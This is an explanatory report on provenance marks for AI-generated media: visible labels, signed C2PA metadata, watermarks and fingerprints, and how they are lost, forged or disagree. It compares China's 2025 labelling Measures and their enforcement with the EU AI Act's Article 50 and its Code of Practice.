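# Mandatory Provenance Marks for AI Content and What Happens When They Disagree

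## What the marks are and how they can disagree

Provenance marks are notices, records and hidden signals that accompany a picture, recording, video or text and give information about where it came from. Photographers and news agencies have long kept such records in their image files. Generative AI has made it hard for people to tell machine-made pictures and voices from recorded ones, so China, South Korea and the European Union now require companies to mark AI-generated content. One item can carry several marks, added by different parties and read by different tools, and a single edit can destroy one mark while leaving another intact. Two marks on the same picture can therefore indicate different origins.

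### The label that people see

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture, a line beside a post, or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. Chinese rules call it an explicit label. The provider, the company that offers the AI system, can add the label when the system generates the content. The label can also come from the deployer, which EU law defines as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A platform, a service that distributes what others post, can put its own label next to the post.

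People can read a visible label without software, but they can also remove it easily, often just by cropping the picture. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that people can also forge these labels and put them on media where they do not belong. A label on a picture therefore shows little more than that somebody put an AI notice there. A missing label shows even less, because the big image generators often add none. ChatGPT adds one to an image only if the user asks for it in the prompt, according to an OpenAI help page. In August 2026, Google made the label on Gemini's images, videos and songs optional except where the law requires it, TechRadar reported.

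### The marks that software reads

Chinese rules call machine-readable marks implicit labels. The simplest is metadata, which is descriptive data stored in a file alongside the content, such as the time of capture or the program that made the picture. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators write it, and anyone with ordinary software can read or change it. A plain metadata entry attributing a picture to an AI system therefore shows only that some person or program put the entry there.

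Signed metadata closes part of that gap with a cryptographic signature, which shows who signed the data and whether it has changed since. The leading form comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that publishes an open standard of the same name. The signed C2PA record attached to a file is called a Content Credential, or a manifest in the specification. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) describes its parts. Statements called "assertions" can cover who made the item, when, with what tool and from what source material. The signing software gathers them into a claim and signs it. One assertion, a hash, is compulsory. It is a number computed from the image's pixels, and it changes if even one pixel changes. Checking software recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. The two differ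 if someone has altered the image since the signing without updating the record.

Content Credentials can be attached to ordinary photographs as well as AI content, so having one does not mark a file as AI-made. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches one to every ordinary JPEG photograph, with a description of how the camera took it. Anyone can also discard the whole record, despite its signature. Uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Viewers should conclude very little from a missing credential, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, because creators may leave the information out for privacy or because their equipment cannot produce it.

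A watermark is an imperceptible signal placed in the pixels, sound or words themselves. The provider usually adds it during generation or immediately afterwards, and only a matching detector can read it. Some companies keep their detectors private, some license them to journalists or platforms, and some open them to the public. Google's SynthID is a prominent watermark, and OpenAI began adding it to images in May 2026 alongside Content Credentials.

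*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that a signature should break when somebody alters the content, whereas an AI watermark should still be detectable after considerable alteration. A watermark detector measures how closely the content fits a hidden pattern and reports how improbable that fit would be if there were no watermark. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a detector run on a billion unmarked photographs would flag about a thousand of them. Text is harder to watermark than pictures or sound, because there are fewer interchangeable choices for the next word in a sentence than for the colour of a patch of sky.

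Strong compression, cropping, added noise and format conversion can make a watermark undetectable. When a detector finds a watermark, a particular provider's system most likely made or altered at least part of the item, though someone may have copied the signal from elsewhere. When it finds none, there could be many reasons. The content may predate the watermark, come from a product that does not apply it, or come from another company whose watermark the detector cannot read. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* adds that very simple pictures may have too little detail to hold a watermark, and that small AI edits may not carry a detectable one.

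Unlike the other marks, a fingerprint is stored in a database rather than in the file. It is a compact description of the content, used to recognise later copies. The provider or the database operator computes it. To check a copy, someone computes the copy's fingerprint and searches the database for a near match. Collomosse and Parsons report that Adobe does this for many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator. A good fingerprint still matches after resizing or recompression, but not after substantial edits. Matching is inexact, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. A match links the copy to a stored item whose history someone has recorded. The lack of a match means only that this database holds nothing similar enough, and doesn't show whether the file ever had metadata.

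### Why regulators ask for more than one

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's marking duties, assumes that in most cases no single technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough. It therefore asks providers to use both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, notes that only C2PA fits the Code's description.

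The marks have largely different strengths. Visible labels reach people who will never open a checking tool. Metadata can hold a detailed editing history but is easily lost. Watermarks survive much of the copying that destroys metadata, but they hold very little data. Collomosse and Parsons put the usual capacity at a few hundred bits at most. Their own system, TrustMark, uses 28 of its 100 bits to correct reading errors. The remaining 72 can give a distinct number to more than 10²¹ images but would hold only nine letters of ordinary text.

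A number in the watermark is still enough to find a lost record. The Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the C2PA standard, describes the procedure in *Durable Content Credentials*. The provider keeps a copy of the Content Credential online and places a short identifier in the watermark. If a picture has no credential attached, checking software decodes the watermark, looks up the identifier and fetches the stored copy. It then compares the picture's fingerprint with the one in the credential, in case the watermark was copied from another picture, and finally verifies the signature. This works only if somebody has stored the record, which a photojournalist protecting a source may well not want.

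### One image from generator to screenshot

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded high street, with a visible label in the corner. The resulting file has that label, a Content Credential signed by OpenAI and a SynthID watermark. Suppose also that a database holds a fingerprint of the image, though the EU Code treats fingerprinting as optional.

The user opens the picture in an editing program, brightens it and crops off the corner, which removes the label. A program that supports C2PA, such as Google Photos, adds the edit to the credential's history and signs the updated record. If the program does not support C2PA, any change, even a brightness adjustment, counts as tampering and makes the credential fail validation, according to Google Cloud's documentation. The watermark will probably still be detectable.

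Next the user posts the picture. Platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads, and Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024 that every social media site routinely removed Content Credentials from them. A platform that reads the credential before discarding it could still put its own label beside the post. Finally, a viewer takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend. The screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata, and it includes the platform's label only if the viewer captured that part of the screen. The watermark has a fair chance of surviving, since the Code lists screenshots among the ordinary operations that marking systems should withstand.

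| Stage | Visible label | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Present, at the user's request | Present and valid | Present | Matches |
| Editing program | Cropped off | Updated by a C2PA program; otherwise invalid or missing | Probably detectable | Probably matches |
| Platform | Only if the platform adds one | Often lost | Probably detectable | Probably matches |
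| Screenshot | Only if inside the captured area | Lost | May be detectable | May match |

The friend who receives the screenshot sees a photograph of a flood with no notice on it. Finding any remaining evidence of its origin requires the right detector or access to the right database.

### Stripping, forgery and mismatch

Stripping is the loss or removal of a mark, whether accidental or deliberate. The platform in the example strips the credential without anyone meaning to deceive. Forgery is adding a mark that gives a false origin. The familiar case is marking a generated image as a camera photograph, but the term also covers marking a genuine photograph as AI-generated, perhaps to discredit it. Young and colleagues call deceptions in either direction "reversal" attacks.

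A mismatch occurs when two marks on the same item support different accounts of its origin. Stripping alone cannot create a mismatch because it only removes a mark. A forged mark creates one only if a second mark contradicts it, so the absence of a mismatch is weak evidence that the marks can be trusted. Mismatches can go unnoticed because software checks the marks separately. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that neither check depends on the other's result, so a credential naming a human author and a watermark indicating AI generation can both pass on one image.

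When two accounts cannot both be true, at least one mark or one reading of a mark is wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which. Someone may have forged the credential or copied the watermark, the signer may have made an honest mistake, or the detector may have raised a false alarm.

### Disagreements that are only apparent

Many marks that seem to conflict were meant to record different things. Sometimes the law never required the missing mark. EU marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but AI systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission, so an image that one of those systems generated in September could lawfully have had no machine-readable mark. The duty to add a visible label is also narrower than the duty to add a machine-readable mark. For images, it covers deep fakes, meaning realistic content that resembles existing people, places,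 objects or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a cartoon dragon with an AI watermark and no visible label complies.

In other cases the file had a mark but lost it in transit, as the flood picture lost its credential. A partial loss can be more confusing than a total one. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that provenance is not always complete and that a file can acquire a new credential after unrecorded changes. If such a credential lists only a recent crop while the watermark indicates AI generation, the two are compatible, because the credential doesn't record how the picture was made. They would conflict if the credential recorded a camera as the source of the whole image.

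The third innocent case is a genuine photograph that someone edited with AI, so both marks are true. If the owner of a Pixel 10 photographs a street and erases a lamp post with an AI tool, Google Photos can show "Media captured with a camera" and "Edited with AI tools" as separate entries for the same picture. IPTC's metadata vocabulary also has a term for composites made partly with generative AI. But a watermark that records only that AI was used, or a label with just the letters "AI", does not distinguish the edited photograph from an image of a street that never existed. The EU Code encourages deployers to add the word "modified" or "generated", but does not require it.

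### Origin and truth

Even a complete and consistent set of marks describes only where an item came from. The European Commission's Code states that its labels are not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy, and C2PA checks only whether the provenance data in a credential is well formed and intact, not whether it is true. An AI-generated diagram of the heart may be anatomically correct, while a real photograph of a flood ten years ago, with a valid credential from the camera, becomes misinformation when someone posts it as a picture of last night's storm. Collomosse and Parsons cite human rights organisations that attribute most visual misinformation to unaltered images used out of context.

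## China's labelling rules and their treatment of incomplete marks

Since 1 September 2025, companies that offer AI generation to the Chinese public have had to put metadata in every file their systems generate and a visible label on anything that might mislead people. Platforms have had to check uploads for marks and add their own notices. These duties come from the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other government bodies issued in March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the wording, size and position of the labels and the format of the metadata. The two documents set out in some detail how to handle missing marks, but mainly just prohibit false ones.

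### Roots in the deep synthesis rules

Chinese regulators had been adding labelling duties since 2019. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) starts with a regulation on online audio and video, which from January 2020 required a prominent label on inauthentic recordings produced with deep learning or virtual reality. From March 2022, services that recommend content by algorithm had to label any unlabelled synthetic material they discovered before passing it on.

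The present system began with the deep synthesis provisions of January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, pictures, sound, video and virtual scenes. Article 16 requires a machine-readable mark on all such content, and Article 17 requires a visible label where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The provisions left the design of both marks largely open. The Measures and the standard specify the design, and they took effect together after a transition of about six months.

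### The visible label

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives the standard in English. The standard has separate rules for each medium. A label on a picture must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must be at an edge or corner, and its characters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side is long. A picture 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high therefore needs characters at least 54 pixels high.

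A video label has to meet the same size rule and appear in the opening picture for at least two seconds at normal speed. The provider may also repeat it in the middle or at the end. A twenty-second clip can therefore comply even if its last eighteen seconds are unlabelled, and anyone who receives only an excerpt may see no label. The Measures also mention a notice around the playback area, but the player displays that notice, so it isn't included when the file is shared.

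Providers can label audio with a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Written text can carry a full phrase or just the letters "AI" as a small corner mark. Chatbots and similar services must also keep a notice on the screen, either near the content or elsewhere in the interface.

These visible labels are compulsory only for services that could confuse or mislead the public, a condition that doesn't apply to the metadata duty. An appendix to the standard gives typical examples of such services, including face swapping, voice imitation, music composition and generating images or video from text. The list is broad, but OCPL notes that the rules don't clearly define what counts as confusing.

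### The metadata and its protection

The required metadata has five elements:

- the content's AI status
- the name or code of the provider
- the provider's unique reference number for the item
- the name or code of the platform that distributed it
- the platform's own reference number

When a provider first writes the metadata, it also enters its own name and number in the fields meant for the platform. A platform that later publishes the file adds its own details.

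The AI status has three possible values: the content is AI-generated, may be AI-generated, or is suspected to be. None covers content recorded by a camera. A file may contain only one metadata record, which has room for only one platform, so a video that passes through four platforms ends up with the details of the fourth. A Chinese metadata label therefore doesn't keep a history as a Content Credential does.

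In a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, defended the decision not to require a record of everyone in the distribution chain. Yu accepted that such a record would make tracing effective, but said it would raise platforms' transmission, storage and processing costs.

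Cost also explains why the compulsory record has so little protection against forgery. The standard reserves one field for the provider and one for the platform, where each can store information to protect the integrity of the content and its label. An appendix shows a digital signature in the provider's field, but using the fields is optional and companies can choose their own form of protection. The EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, asks for signed metadata.

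A file can thus meet the Chinese standard with an unsigned record, which does not prove that the named provider made the content. The provider could check the reference number against its own records, but the Measures do not require platforms to request this check. Even a match would not prove the content's origin, because a forger could copy a real number.

A watermark could supply separate evidence. Article 5 of the Measures encourages providers to add one, and the standard permits but does not require it. In the official questions and answers published with the text in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC said that watermarking multimedia files was still technically difficult or might increase companies' costs. Yu added that many small and medium-sized sites lacked the technical capacity. Plain metadata is therefore the only machine-readable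 mark that Chinese law requires.

### What a platform must do with an upload

Article 6 of the Measures sets out a platform's duties in order. The English text in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) and the separate translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) both give the following steps.

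1. The platform checks the file's metadata. If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must put a prominent notice beside the post, stating that the content is AI-generated.
2. If the platform finds no metadata label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice must state that it may be.
3. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation, the notice must state that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

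In each case the platform also adds its own metadata, which records the content's status, the platform's name or code, and a reference number. The platform must give users a way to declare AI content and remind them to do so.

The rules give more weight to metadata than to a user's declaration. An unsigned metadata entry is enough for a notice that a video "is" AI-generated, but if there is only a user's declaration, the notice is that it "may be". A visible label counts for even less. A clip with "AI-generated" in its corner, but no metadata or declaration, is only "suspected" of being AI-generated.

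It is less clear whether platforms must actively search for traces. OCPL reads Article 6 as requiring platforms to detect unlabelled AI content. Yu wrote that the system does not make detection compulsory, given what platforms can recognise, and relies on users' declarations and platforms' identification of traces. Article 6's wording fits Yu's account better, because it makes detection the condition for a notice and sets no standard for how hard a platform must look or how often it may be wrong.

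### One video through all three steps

Suppose someone in China generates a twenty-second video of a flooded high street. The provider puts a visible label in the first two seconds and adds metadata containing the status "is AI-generated", the provider's name and a reference number.

If the user uploads the original file, the platform reads the metadata and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated, which is the strongest notice. The platform also replaces the provider's details in the metadata's distributor field with its own, but the file still identifies the company whose system made the video.

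If a messaging app compresses the video and drops its metadata before the upload, and the user ticks the box declaring AI content, the platform adds a notice that the video may be AI-generated and records the status "may be" in the new metadata. The platform knows who uploaded the file, but the provider's name and number were lost with the original metadata, so nothing in the file shows which system generated it.

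In a third case, the metadata is missing and the user declares nothing. If the platform's software detects the label in the opening seconds, or finds signs of AI generation in the images, the platform adds a notice that the video is suspected AI content. If the opening is missing from the copy and the software finds no other signs of AI generation, Article 6 requires no notice.

| What reaches the platform | Notice beside the video | Status in the platform's metadata |
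|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the video as AI-generated | Is AI-generated | Is |
| No metadata label, but a user's declaration | May be AI-generated | May be |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces | Suspected to be AI-generated | Suspected |
| Nothing that the platform detects | None required | None |

The same flood video can thus have a different status on each of four platforms, although nobody has forged anything. The statuses differ because they reflect how much evidence remained when the video reached each platform, but a viewer who compares the posts could easily mistake the differences for a dispute about the video's origin.

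Article 6 does not cover some reposted videos. Suppose another user downloads the copy marked "may be" and uploads it to a second platform without a declaration. The file now has a metadata label, so the provisions for files without one do not literally apply, but the label does not clearly identify the video as AI-generated, as the first step requires. A sensible platform would presumably repeat the weaker notice.

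### When the marks contradict each other

Article 6 covers missing marks. It has no procedure for comparing two marks, deciding which is more reliable or telling viewers that they conflict. In many conflicts, the order of its checks still determines the outcome, which is nearly always an AI notice.

If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated but the user insists on having filmed it, the platform follows the metadata, because the first step does not depend on what the user declares. If the file has no Chinese metadata label but contains a camera's Content Credential and a watermark that indicates AI generation, the watermark would count as a trace and the platform would have to label the video suspected AI content. The camera's credential would not change this, because the sequence does not include it. If the metadata and a watermark identify different providers, the notice is the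 same whichever is correct, and it remains unresolved which company made the video.

The rule works worst when the only false mark is an AI label on genuine footage. A platform that follows Article 6 must then tell the public that the footage is AI-generated, using the strongest of the three notices. The Measures contain no procedure for the person who filmed it to have the notice corrected. When two metadata labels in one file conflict, the standard allows only one to remain but does not specify which.

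### Content without a visible label

Under Article 9, a provider may lawfully supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first set out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for the content in a user agreement, and must keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. The metadata must still stay in the file.

The user may keep the unlabelled file or work on it privately, but Article 10 requires the user to declare the AI content and label it with the platform's tool before publishing it. The CAC presented the exemption as a response to industry's needs. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but does not want a notice across the picture. Some companies charge for unlabelled output. According to OCPL, ByteDance's image and video generator Jimeng, known abroad as Dreamina, omits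 the visible label for paying subscribers but not for free users.

An unlabelled picture with intact metadata may therefore come from a compliant provider. If the metadata is also lost, the logs may be the only link between the picture and the person who requested it, and the provider may delete them after six months.

Article 10 also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the required labels. It bans supplying tools or services for these acts, and harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. The ban can therefore cover adding a false AI label to a genuine photograph as well as removing a true one. The word "maliciously" limits the ban. The Measures do not define it, but a messaging app that drops metadata during routine compression would probably not count as malicious.

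### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Measures set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other laws. Police were already using such laws before labelling became compulsory. According to Geopolitechs, in March 2025 they detained an internet user named Xu for eight days for spreading an AI-written story about a celebrity's gambling losses.

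The first major labelling action that the CAC disclosed under the new rules came in February 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. Platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included missing labels, invented incidents and impersonations of public figures.

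In April the CAC turned to providers. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) named three ByteDance products: Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng. Jianying is the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut, and Maoxiang lets people create and talk to AI characters (Jiang, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, 2026). The authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the labelling failures, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but did not publish details of those penalties. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 rules on generative AI and the labelling rules among the laws the products had breached.

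Later campaigns produced much larger numbers, but most of those numbers cover more than AI labelling. The CAC's July notice, in 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), covers unregistered models, weak safety filters and poisoned training data as well as poor labelling. A separate campaign concerned labels on short videos. 崔's *短视频内容标注不规范？* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the campaign's published cases, in which actors staged scenes of hardship or family quarrels without marking them as fiction. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the totals for a September update on false, violent and vulgar AI content, impersonation and harm to minors.

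| Announcement in 2026 | Main target | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised; over 543,000 items removed |
| April | Labelling failures in three ByteDance products | Orders to correct, warnings and unspecified penalties |
| July, AI services | Registration, safety, data poisoning and labelling | Over 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts dealt with; over 6 million items removed |
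| July, short videos | Missing or wrong labels, chiefly on staged fiction | Over 241,000 videos removed; 21,000 accounts dealt with; 1.275 million labels corrected or added |
| September | Harmful or deceptive AI content | Over 5.61 million items removed; 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps dealt with |

The campaigns overlap in time and subject, so adding up the rows would be misleading. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that more than 98,000 accounts were removed for unlabelled AI content, but it is a machine-written summary and therefore weaker evidence than the regulator's own counts.

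None of these totals shows what share of AI content has the required marks. Yu's article reports that in the first four months major providers labelled more than 150 billion items and major platforms added notices to more than 220 million, but it doesn't estimate how many items should have been labelled. OCPL puts uploads to the Chinese internet at more than 130 million videos a day, so the 543,000 items removed in February are equal to less than 0.5 per cent of one day's video uploads. The same study reports that many obviously AI-generated videos remained unlabelled on two large platforms in June 2026, while human artists complained that platforms had wrongly flagged their work.

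### Guidelines and rules added since

Most of the later additions explain how to comply with the 2025 standard. In August 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued six practice guidelines on metadata for text, images, audio and video, the protection of that metadata, and the detection of AI content (MLex, *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*, 2025). The detection guideline is meant to help platforms with material that they can only suspect is AI-generated, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). OCPL describes it as non-binding and vague, and finds no measurable standard in force for how well a platform must detect AI content.

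A rule that took effect on 1 September 2026 requires producers of AI-generated micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes for phones, to put a notice in a prominent place in every episode, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 (*中國9月起施行新規*, 2026). Viewers who start in the middle of a series are therefore less likely to miss the notice than if it appeared only at the beginning.

Yu's article also set out plans for better watermarking and detection technology, recognition of metadata labels across platforms, and guidelines for AI agents and digital humans. Of these, cross-platform recognition would matter most for the reposted flood video, because the second platform needs a way to handle the first platform's uncertain finding.

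### Tracing, censorship and the limits of a correct label

The CAC says the rules are meant to help users recognise false information, reduce the misuse of AI and support the technology's healthy development at reasonable cost. It also openly aims to trace content by establishing what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. China Daily (2026) describes the required metadata as a means of "tracing responsibility".

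The metadata contains a provider and a reference number but not the user's name. Investigators can use these details to find the provider's own records, which must include the recipient if the content has no visible label. Article 12 also requires companies to share labelling information to support action against illegal activity. These rules can help investigators find a fraudster or the author of a political satire, and the Measures contain no separate safeguard for anonymous speech. But because the file keeps only the last platform's details, investigators may have to trace a much-shared video back from one platform to the next, and they have no starting point if the copy has no metadata.

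The argument that labelling also serves censorship rests mainly on who enforces it and what else they remove. Yu's article lists national security and a "clean and upright cyberspace" among the aims, alongside protecting users from fraud. In June 2026 the CAC penalised accounts for AI-generated military falsehoods that it said had damaged the armed forces' image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). The September cases in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include accounts that had used AI to rewrite the classics *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The CAC objected to their vulgar plots and distorted characters, and its notice does not mention a missing label. These cases do not show that the labelling rules themselves prohibit satire or unwelcome opinions, but they show that the CAC targets deception, poor taste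 and harm to the state's reputation through the same AI campaigns. Its removal totals are therefore poor evidence of how much deception the labels have prevented.

Other critics want the authorities and platforms to intervene more. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (张, 2026), an October commentary in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a series of AI-generated boys called "Xiao Hai" who wept on camera about poverty and single-parent homes. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and one travelled alone by train to visit. The accounts had labelled the videos as AI-generated, as the rules require, but the text was small and some viewers missed it or did not understand it. The commentary concludes that labelling had become a way to get away with fraud, and it urges platforms to check who holds the account and whether the content is true, as well as whether it is labelled.

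## The European Union's rules on marking and labelling

The EU's AI Act splits marking and labelling between two parties, whereas Chinese law makes the provider responsible for both the metadata in a file and, in many cases, a visible label. In the EU, the provider of a generative AI system must put a machine-readable mark on its output (Article 50(2)). The deployer must add a visible label, but only to deep fakes and to certain texts on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)). Much AI content in Europe therefore lawfully has a hidden mark but no visible label.

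Article 50 does not prescribe a technique, but the Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes measures that companies can adopt to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain which companies and content the article covers. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

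### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make sure that people can detect the marks. A company that watermarks every picture but gives nobody a detector has therefore not complied. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The European Commission takes "reliable" to mean that a system can distinguish the provider's output from other content under normal conditions, and "robust" to mean that it can still do so after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks.

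People must be able to notice and understand the visible label under Article 50(4) without any tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. Each new viewer must also see the label no later than when they first encounter the content. If people are likely to start watching a video partway through, a notice at the beginning is not enough on its own. Under the Chinese standard, by contrast, a label shown for two seconds at the start is enough.

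### Marked content without a visible label

Suppose again that somebody generates a realistic picture of a flooded high street. In EU law the picture is a deep fake even if no such street exists, because the European Commission includes scenes that could plausibly exist. A newspaper that generates and publishes the picture must label it, but a private person who generates it and posts it on social media need not, because the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include deep fakes that individuals spread on social media. The provider must mark the file in both cases.

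The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity, so an influencer who makes a living from posts has to label deep fakes. A platform that only hosts the picture is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.

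Much professional content also needs no label because it isn't a deep fake. Fantasy scenes like the cartoon dragon clearly aren't deep fakes, and some realistic images aren't either. For example, an advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deep fake if it does not mislead people about the car, though the provider would normally still have to mark the picture because AI generated part of it. Whether content is a deep fake depends on how it would appear to its foreseeable audience, including children or elderly people if they are likely to see it, regardless of the deployer's intentions.

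For text, the duty to label is narrower still. It covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least include fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. If an AI system substantially rewrites the text after the review, the exemption lapses. An AI-written news article that an editor has properly checked can appear without a label, although the system that wrote it had to watermark the text.

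Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure when they contain deep fakes, but it can appear in the credits, in an exhibition leaflet or on the entrance ticket. Someone who sees only a clip from a film may therefore not see the disclosure.

Article 50(5) requires providers, too, to inform people by the time of first exposure. The Commission interprets "first exposure" to a machine-readable mark as the moment when a person opens a detector to verify the content. The provider therefore need not inform somebody who scrolls past the flood picture without checking it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and observes that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The criticism is fair for people who have no reason to be suspicious. For those who are suspicious,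 the value of the mark depends on how easily they can find and use the right detector.

### Content that needs no machine-readable mark

Article 50(2) does not apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing, when it does not substantially alter the user's material, or when the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission treats spelling correction, noise reduction, red-eye removal and colouring black-and-white film as minor changes. Removing a person from a photograph requires a mark if it changes what the photograph means. An AI translation of an article needs no mark, but an AI summary of it does.

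The article does not cover some kinds of output, including computer code, single words, image captions and messages that pass only between machines. Strictly technical documents that stay within a company may also go unmarked. So may scenes that a video game generates in real time, provided that marking is not feasible, nobody records them and the players know about the AI. Free and open-source systems get no general exemption.

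Providers and deployers also do not have to mark or label pictures, recordings and videos that they generated before 2 August 2026. For example, a flood picture generated in July 2026 can lawfully circulate for years without a mark. However, public-interest text generated before 2 August needs a label if someone publishes it on or after that date and no exception applies.

### Signed metadata and a watermark

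Companies that sign the provider section of the European Commission's Code must also use its two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, for text documents such as PDFs. The metadata need only include whether AI generated or manipulated the content, a digital signature and, if the system has access to the time, a timestamp. The Code encourages but does not require providers to add the names of the company and the AI system.

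The EU record can therefore contain less information than its Chinese counterpart, but it is harder to change without detection. China's regulator wants to use the record to trace content to its source, whereas under the Commission's Guidelines the marks concern how the content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

Under the Code, providers must keep their private signing keys confidential, except where the setting does not permit it, for example when the AI system runs on a user's own computer. Anyone who obtained such a key could sign files that the system never made, so a valid signature from an exempt system is weaker evidence of origin.

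Plain text in a chat window or on a web page cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A short AI-written post may therefore have no mark at all. Text in a PDF should have both metadata and a watermark, but copying a long paragraph into a message preserves at most the watermark. Text watermarks have also been contentious because of claims that they make AI writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported in August that experts rejected these claims and that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude.

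A product that keeps its output inside a closed environment, such as a car's navigation system, needs only one layer if technical measures stop people from exporting the output. Providers may add fingerprints or logs, but these are not enough on their own. The Code also allows a provider to use a single technique in future if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers.

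### Marks that are already in the file

When someone gives an AI system an existing picture to edit, signatories must make their best efforts to keep the picture's metadata marks, where this is technically feasible and an open standard makes the marks recognisable. They may still replace metadata in good faith to keep it accurate. A camera photograph edited with AI, such as the Pixel 10 street scene without its lamp post, should therefore ideally keep its camera record alongside the tool's own AI marks.

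The same measure can preserve a false record. Signatories are not responsible for other parties' metadata, and the Code does not require them to check whether it is true. If a generated picture arrives with a false camera record, a compliant tool may keep that record and add a truthful AI mark that contradicts it.

This duty to preserve marks covers metadata but not watermarks, so an AI tool that redraws a picture may weaken an earlier company's watermark without breaching the duty. Signatories must also use their terms of use or documentation to prohibit users from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks. Providers of open-source systems need only alert users that not doing so is good practice. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools for circumventing the marks.

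Article 50 places duties only on providers and deployers, so it does not ban users from removing or forging marks. China's Measures prohibit anyone from maliciously removing or forging a label. In the EU, a person who puts a false AI mark on someone else's genuine photograph may break other laws, but Article 50 gives the photographer no specific remedy.

### Free detectors and signed results

Each signatory must supply a detector for every kind of mark it uses, which it can do by publishing a specification, distributing software or running an online service. If the public may encounter the content, the public must have access to the detector free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations. An online detector must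 delete uploaded content immediately after checking it.

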